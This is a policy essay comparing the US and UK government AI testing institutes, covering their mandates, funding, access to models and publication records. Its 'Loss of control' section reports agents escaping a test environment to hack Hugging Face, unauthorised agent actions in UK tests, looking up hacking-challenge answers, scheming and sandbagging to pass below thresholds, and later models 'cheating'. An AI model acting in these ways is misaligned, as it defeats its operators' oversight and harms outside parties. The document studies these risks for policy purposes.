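The institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to public safety and individual rights as well as to national security. In the Commerce Department's accompanying statement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she wanted the rules for AI to come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". In October 2024, Biden's memorandum NSM-25 set out specific tests for some of these risks, namely hacking, biological and chemical weapons and "system autonomy". It also included privacy, free expression and civil rights where appropriate.

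Her successor, Howard Lutnick, gave the institute different priorities in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. These priorities did not include discrimination, individual rights or human control of AI.

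A year later, Trump's order on testing asked for a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and nothing else.

| Risk | 2024 strategy and NSM-25 | June 2025 brief | Benchmark in the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Included | Included | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Loss of control | Partly, as "system autonomy" | Not named | Omitted |
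| Discrimination | Included, under individual and civil rights | Not named | Omitted |
| Effects on users | Partly, under public safety and privacy | Not named | Omitted |
| Effects on work | Not named | Not named | Omitted |

Trump's order did not change the institute's own brief, and the institute was still working on chemical risks that autumn, so its work remained broader than the new benchmark. Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", which allowed for other risks, and the institute still had a head of AI safety in July 2026.

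None of the three columns includes AI's effects on work, so security patrons have little to do with the omission. Trump's AI Action Plan assigned research on those effects to the Labor Department, which is better suited to it than a laboratory that tests unreleased models.

### Why the scope changed

Party politics explains most of what disappeared in 2025. The 2024 Republican platform, which The National quotes, promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI because it imposed "radical left-wing ideas", and to support AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement. It dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", also for the sake of "human flourishing". The shared phrase suggests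 that the new wording came from the president's party rather than the NSA.

The Action Plan went further that July, telling NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the harms of AI. Lutnick's complaint about regulation in the name of national security also suggests that he was not acting on behalf of the security agencies.

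NSM-25 is further evidence that the agencies were not to blame. Biden included civil rights in it even though it was a national security document, so a president who cares about discrimination can evidently have a security mandate cover it.

The agencies may still have influenced what survived, since tests for hacking and weapons helped Lutnick justify keeping the institute, while tests for discrimination had no comparable use to anyone in the administration. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to his colleague MacKenzie. Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Both descriptions are reasonable. Carson is right if the core mission was to test models for dangerous abilities, but the 2024 strategy had promised more.

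The agencies' influence on the June 2026 benchmark is harder to judge. The benchmark's scope very closely matches the interests of the agencies in charge of it. But the alarm that spring was about Mythos's skill at hacking, so officials may have chosen the problem first and then the agencies that deal with it. If a future alarm were about biology and the government still tested only for hacking, the agencies' interests would be the more likely explanation.

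### What NIST still does

Much of NIST's AI work takes place outside the institute and is less tied to security. In 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium has six task groups, according to ExecutiveGov.

| Task group | Work | Which omitted risks it might cover |
|---|---|---|
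| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Tools for checking that a system suits its purpose, and draft standards | Any of them, indirectly |
| Annotation for risks and validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, through NIST's ARIA programme | Effects on users |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Any of them, indirectly |
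| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerabilities | Bias, mainly in intelligence analysis |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing data, models and tests | Any of them, indirectly |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared approaches to measurement | None |

The ARIA group comes closest to what the institute lost, because ARIA studies how AI affects people who use it in realistic conditions. The bias group is less promising than its name suggests. It works with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, to make language models more useful to intelligence analysts.

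Some of the methods would also work for testing for ordinary discrimination. To find out whether a model treats two ethnic groups differently, a tester can change only the names in a document, such as a job application or a report on a foreign riot, and compare the answers. But a tester working for IARPA will choose the riot report, and the results won't show whether a hiring program is fair.

It is also unclear how much the consortium does. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since it began in 2024. That period began under Biden, when the consortium still had "safety" in its name.

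The institute's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) concerns AI that federal employees will use. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the institute will help the GSA choose benchmarks, interpret them and test models in real federal work. The two will also write checklists for other agencies. The agreement could lead to useful tests, such as checking whether a model that sorts disability claims gives the same advice when only the claimant's name changes.

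A large buyer, unlike the institute, can also make testing a condition of a contract. In a separate draft clause, the GSA proposed government tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors. But depending on how officials define ideological content, a model could pass that test and still treat disabled claimants badly. The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its criteria or whether it would publish the assessments. The tests would cover only what the government buys, which leaves out most of the chatbots that teenagers use.

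NIST's July 2026 evaluation platform measures how well AI models perform, not the harm they may cause. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that outside experts can submit data and tasks in their own field, and NIST scores leading models on them. Developers can also submit models. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle both images and text. In principle, a children's hospital could submit a test of how models answer distressed teenagers, but it would have to build the test itself and NIST would have to accept it.

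In August NIST also joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme for using AI in science, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). This is civilian work, but its purpose is to help people use AI.

NIST's most widely useful contribution may be its guidance on statistics. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes how the guidance separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of 100 right, its accuracy on that set is exactly 80%. As an estimate of its accuracy on all similar questions, 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, assuming the 100 are a random sample.

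Suppose a hiring model approves 80 of 100 applications from men and 74 of 100 equally good ones from women. The six-point gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and the model may not be discriminating. NIST has given testers the means to avoid mistaking such a gap for discrimination, but it has not assigned anyone to test hiring models.

Together these projects replace some of the methods the institute might have developed, but not the tests. None of them makes a named office responsible for checking unreleased models for discrimination or harm to users and publishing the results. The institute never did much of this testing either, even in its two full reports of 2024, so in 2025 it mostly lost the promise of doing it.

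### Loss of control

An AI system is out of control when it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. It is hard to say whether a security mandate covers this risk, because such a system can do the same things as a hacker.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. The incident was both a security breach at Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to control its own agents.

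Under a security mandate, evaluators would probably have tested whether the agents could break into a company like Hugging Face, but they would have been much less likely to test whether the agents would try to without instructions. Evaluators call the first a capability and the second a propensity, and a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" measures only the capability. Two models could solve the same 80% of its tasks even if one always stays inside its test environment and the other sometimes leaves.

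Propensity also takes more testing to measure, because the behaviour may be rare. In the UK institute's tests that same July, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. If every run carried that risk, a tester who did ten runs would have about a 43% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions. For a behaviour that occurs once in 200 runs, a tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

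The institute's work on agents before July was mostly about outside attackers. In May its staff and colleagues at NIST's cybersecurity centre presented slides listing tests of agent hijacking, attacks on American companies' agent products and public competitions in attacking agents (NCCoE, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA's advice on adopting agents, published the same month, listed "behavior risks" as one of five kinds of danger. The NSA had therefore named the problem by then, but testing for it is much harder than listing it.

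The institute had seen a mild form of the behaviour when GPT-5 and o3 looked up the solutions to hacking challenges. Testers have to watch for this because it spoils the score, so they had more reason to treat it as cheating than to ask what else a model might do to get an answer.

Trump's June order was not written with an attack in mind like the one on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had chosen to make. According to the Federal Register text, the order's purposes include hardening computer systems against "external threats", and it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

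Supporters of a security mandate can answer that hacking tests did reveal the problem, since Transformer points out that every such incident reported by early August happened while someone was testing hacking ability. But the testers found the incidents by accident, and only after several days at best and weeks or months in some cases. They would probably have noticed sooner if they had watched for uninstructed actions as closely as they watched the scores. A broader mission doesn't guarantee quick detection, since the UK institute studies loss of control and also took days to detect its own incident.

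Security agencies have their own reasons to care about controlling AI. The Action Plan argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with the institute's help.

Control incidents became a much more prominent subject after the Hugging Face attack. The October guidance from the institute, the NSA and CISA put them in a separate category from attacks directed by an adversary. Members of a new consortium group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment commented on the guidance, ExecutiveGov reported. By November, NIST was considering adding a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI to its main guide to computer incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

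Congress also treated the subject as a security matter. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified before a Senate homeland security subcommittee at a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, also testified. He studies "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals and hides its real abilities. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) calls it "a new kind of insider threat".

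That phrase is a good way to interest an intelligence service, which worries constantly about employees betraying it. The NSA also has a more technical reason to study scheming. A model that can hide its abilities might deliberately fail enough hacking tasks to score below the agency's secret threshold, and the benchmark results would then be falsely reassuring about the models it is meant to detect.

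But the comparison with a disloyal employee could narrow the research. Security officers usually deal with insiders by limiting their access and logging what they do. Those measures would help against an agent that steals passwords, but they would not explain how training produced such an agent. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, while the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind what the models could do. If she is right, the security response has so far addressed mainly containment, which is the easier half of the problem.

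A security mandate can include loss of control. American security agencies have accepted this since October 2026, but they were slow to do so and it took a break-in to persuade them. They may take longer to accept that their mandate covers control problems that never cause a break-in.

### Do patrons forbid subjects or make others more attractive?

Historians of physics have had a similar argument about military money. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that American physicists after the Second World War, when the armed forces paid for much of their work, thought they were still choosing their own subjects but had lost control of where their discipline was going. Military support drew them towards techniques and devices, and away from understanding nature for its own sake. One of his main examples was the maser, a device for amplifying microwaves that led to the laser.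 Charles Townes came up with the maser in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves.

In his reply, *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles accepted that the military had shaped physics but denied that it had pulled the subject away from some truer course. He held that physics is whatever physicists do, and that nobody can say what they would have done without the Cold War. Many physicists had helped build the system that paid them, and that system also supported research on fundamental particles with no obvious military use.

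A patron can forbid a subject, or it can leave people free to study it but make another subject more rewarding. Neither historian's argument depends on generals forbidding subjects. Critics of the US institute sometimes fail to distinguish these two kinds of influence, although proving each requires different evidence.

There is good evidence that politicians have imposed prohibitions at NIST. The Action Plan's instruction to remove certain references is close to a ban on words, and the White House halted the institute's model reports. No comparable order from a security agency is known.

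The claim about rewards fits the security agencies better. If a researcher at the institute has time for one new project and chooses hacking, the NSA will lend her a specialist and a secure room, and officials will be waiting for the results. If she chooses discrimination in hiring, she will have to find her own experts and may have no readers in government. Nobody forbids the second project, but most people in her position would choose the first. The same process seems to have shaped the consortium's bias group, where work on bias continued because it became useful to intelligence analysts.

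Kevles would ask how anyone knows what the institute would have studied without the agencies' influence. The 2024 strategy reflected Biden's politics as much as the 2025 brief reflected Trump's, so it is not a neutral baseline. The researcher may also have preferred to study hacking all along. Kevles's objection makes the agencies' influence hard to measure, but it gives no reason to think the influence is small.

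One difference between the two cases favours Forman's side. Military money greatly expanded American physics, so physicists could take up new subjects without giving up old ones. The institute's budget has not grown, so each new hacking test leaves its staff less time for everything else.

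## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as a comparison

The UK institute does much the same work as the US institute with about eight times the funding. It tests unreleased models with their developers' consent, works closely with intelligence and defence bodies, and has no statutory basis. It continued to publish results about American models in 2026, so an evaluator can evidently work with security agencies and still publish. It is less clear why the American institute didn't do the same.

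### Money, owner and partners

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year. That is about $88 million, close to what the Associated Press's one-eighth figure implies. The column also reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at £66 million a year.

The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $160 million, or 16 years of the US institute's funding from Congress. If ministers spread it over three years, the British institute's yearly budget would rise by about 60%. The technology trade association techUK had asked for the increase before the Budget, as it noted in *Budget Bytes*.

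For most of its existence, the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Andy Burnham abolished that department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random.

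Both institutes moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Burnham announced the British move publicly and let his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet. Within months, his chancellor allocated more money to the institute. The American move was informal, if the anonymous accounts are right, and brought no budget.

The institute's closest security partner is probably the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, but much of its work is public, such as advising companies on how to protect their computers. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, described the other partnerships in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helps the institute assess scientific abilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes. The Home Office, the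 interior ministry, has a joint team with the institute to study criminal uses of AI. The institute also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the wider "national security community".

These bodies give the institute expertise and tasks, but its main patrons are ministers, and its known funding comes from the government's general budget. The role of these bodies is similar to that of the American agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce.

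### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

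In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. These statements are easier to reconcile with the decision to drop bias if the institute had never done much work on it. The two joint reports of 2024 did not cover bias, which supports that reading. But the institute's public purpose had been broader than security. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* associated "safety" with misinformation and AI's effects on society, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate.

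The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the partnership with the defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* said the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that the models' weaknesses could make this dangerous. The objection resembles the one about the NSA, which wants to use the models it evaluates. A year later, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes included the renaming in a list of things that damage public trust, calling it "not helpful" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026).

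The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government was therefore promoting a company's products while its institute tested them, a conflict of interest unrelated to the intelligence services.

Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. That division of labour was reasonable, because studying a hiring program does not usually require access to an unreleased frontier model, but it left nobody clearly responsible for testing those models for discrimination. The department has since closed. The Cabinet Office's account of the reorganisation gives online safety and misinformation to the culture department but does not mention bias in AI.

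The British government funds a separate body, the AI Economics Institute, to study a subject outside the AI Security Institute's security mandate. The Treasury is giving this government-backed research body another £23 million over three years to study AI's effects on jobs, productivity and living standards.

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition to the institute's own programme. One of its first subjects was how to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, a harm that an American evaluator under the NSA might have little reason to study. Britain's security partners also included the Home Office, which brought the concerns of a ministry responsible for policing. The range of harms a security mandate covers therefore depends partly on which security bodies are involved.

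Loss of control also stayed in the programme. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from their misuse. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, named risks from autonomous systems alongside hacking, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

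Britain's Labour government dropped bias as a subject four months before Lutnick announced his priorities, which makes it harder to attribute the same change in the American programme to party politics. A security mandate may tend to push the subject out whichever party is in power. Kyle may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, since he spoke only days after Vance's speech in Paris. One announcement isn't enough evidence to tell which mattered more.

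### What the institute published in 2026

The institute published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May. The US institute had not produced a full report of this kind on a named American model since 2024.

The institute also reported in May that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Length here means roughly how long the task would take a human expert. Doubling every five months amounts to about a fivefold increase each year.

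A hospital or bank can use this figure to judge how quickly it needs to improve its defences, but an attacker learns almost nothing from it about how to break in. It is a good example of security research that a government can publish with little risk.

The joint study of Kimi K3 came in July. In August the institute reported that agents in its own July tests had acted against outsiders without permission. When Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents in September, he included the institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The government deserves credit for disclosing an embarrassing failure by its own testers. However, some of those affected were outside the institute and might have complained, so secrecy would have been risky as well as wrong.

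The institute has also studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond its assigned task or breaks rules the testers have told it about. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the research as suggesting that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. This research is close to the study of propensity, which a benchmark of hacking ability does not measure.

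In June the institute's researchers contributed to a paper, not yet peer reviewed, on how well AI persuades people. This is the best example of research outside the usual topics of weapons and hacking. But security services also have reasons to care about persuasion, because a persuasive model could help a foreign government spread propaganda or a criminal commit fraud. The British record therefore shows that an evaluator with a security mandate can study a wide range of behaviour, but it gives much less reason to expect research on unfair hiring or lonely teenagers.

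Nobody outside government knows how much the institute has left unpublished. It withheld its biology findings in 2024 and may have many similar results, so even a long list of publications could be a small share of its work. That share matters when comparing it with the US institute, whose total of 40-odd evaluations is public. The two institutes can be compared on whether they publish anything substantial about current American models, and in 2026 only the British one did so regularly.

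### Access without a statute

The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was concerned in 2024 by reports that some developers had not given the institute access to models before release, although they had agreed to do so at the first AI safety summit in November 2023.

The problem came back in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute's partners in the intelligence and defence services had evidently been unable to guarantee access, and it is hard to see how they could have, since they have no more power than the institute to make an American company give access to an unreleased model.

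*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published on 12 October, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models following work with developers and "the US Government". The wording suggests that Washington had some influence over whether British testers saw the models, though the announcement did not explain what that influence was. If so, the British institute partly depends on the same White House that halted the US institute's reports, and it could lack new findings to publish even if it remained free to publish them.

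British governments have been slow to deal with this weakness. Before the renaming, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark made no commitment about the institute and replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament). In 2026 Lord Tarassenko sought to amend a cybersecurity bill to address the institute's powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

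That November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagreed about safety. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models as one of ten gaps. If the institute found that a model would help amateurs hack into hospitals, but the developer thought its filters were good enough, the institute could publish a warning but the developer could still release the model.

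The committee wanted a separate regulator, rather than the institute, to have powers to demand independent checks and delay or stop a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would supply the technical evidence. Developers may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them, but they will soon learn that whatever they show the testers may reach the regulator.

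### Why the outcomes differ

The two institutes have enough in common to rule out some simple explanations.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million from Congress, plus a temporary loan | About £66 million, before the new money |
| Owner until July 2026 | A civilian department | A civilian department |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
| Work with intelligence and defence bodies | Yes | Yes |
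| Loss of control in its 2025 priorities | Not named | Named |
| Evaluations of named American models published in 2026 | No full reports | At least two |

Ownership by a civilian department explains very little, because a civilian department owned the US institute too. The British institute published its August report after moving to the Cabinet Office, though a few months is too short to judge the new arrangement. An evaluator seems to depend less on which department owns it than on whether the people in charge want its results published.

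Funding explains more of the difference. With £66 million a year, the institute can employ its own specialists and study persuasion without dropping a hacking test. It is also better placed than NIST was in 2006 to tell an intelligence agency that it is wrong. But funding cannot explain the American halt, because officials could have given a better-funded institute the same instruction.

Ministers' support accounts for that part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why they supported the institute. The institute began under a Conservative government, survived the change to Labour, and then received more money under a second Labour prime minister. Narayan used its findings in Parliament, which made them harder to suppress later. This explanation is nearly circular, since funding an evaluator and quoting its reports are by definition ways of supporting it.

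One reason may be that, as the committee noted, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. Testing is one of the few ways Britain can influence them, and techUK called the institute one of the country's "most credible contributions" to AI internationally. A report on the faults of an American model also does little harm to British industry. The US institute's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi likewise did little harm to American industry, and each institute has been most open about foreign models.

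Britain may face a conflict of interest as it invests in its own AI companies. The Cabinet Office now owns the institute and shares control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British firms. If the institute found a serious flaw in a company the fund had backed, the Cabinet Office would have reasons both to publish the finding and to delay it.

The intelligence services' habits may also help. GCHQ deals with the public through the NCSC, whose staff are used to deciding what they can safely say about a threat. The NCSC and the institute jointly issued October's announcement, which included new work on responding to incidents with AI agents. But the NSA has a public-facing centre too, and it signed the American guidance on runaway agents that same month. The difference in powers matters more. The NSA's director applies a secret threshold to new models. The British services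 have had less to keep secret because nobody has asked them to make an official judgement of that kind, and the MPs' committee complained that Britain had no defined risk thresholds at all.

For similar reasons, the British institute has not had to compete with another government tester. The defence laboratory and the NCSC contribute to its work, and neither is publicly known to run its own programme for testing unreleased models. In the United States, the NSA was building its own classified tests and seeking direct access to developers. British intelligence chiefs who want to know what a new model can do have a much better reason than their American counterparts to keep the civilian institute strong.

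The 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with runaway agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. It also funded a £70 million centre at the NCSC for finding weaknesses in computer systems and a £100 million laboratory for AI and biological threats. None has the institute's job of testing models. But the new unit will need people who understand how agents misbehave, and the laboratory will have up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Either could start doing similar tests, and would then compete with the institute for staff and for the companies' attention.

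Comparing Britain with the United States cannot separate these causes, because the two countries differ in nearly all of them. Britain has a better-funded institute, more supportive ministers, fewer frontier developers and no rival tester, and any of these could have made the others more likely. Changes within one country are more informative. The US institute had much the same budget and the same parent department in 2024 and 2026, but it published full reports on American models only in 2024, when NSA specialists were already helping it. Between those years, the president and the NSA's role in testing changed. This suggests that political support and control of the tests are more likely than lack of money or the NSA's participation to explain why the institute stopped publishing such reports.

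The British case also gives only limited support to the idea that security agencies protect an evaluator. No government is known to have tried to close the institute, so there is no known case of a British intelligence chief saving it. National security did help ministers justify the institute's budget. John Healey, the chancellor, announced the new money after calling national security the government's first duty, an argument he could make without GCHQ funding the institute.
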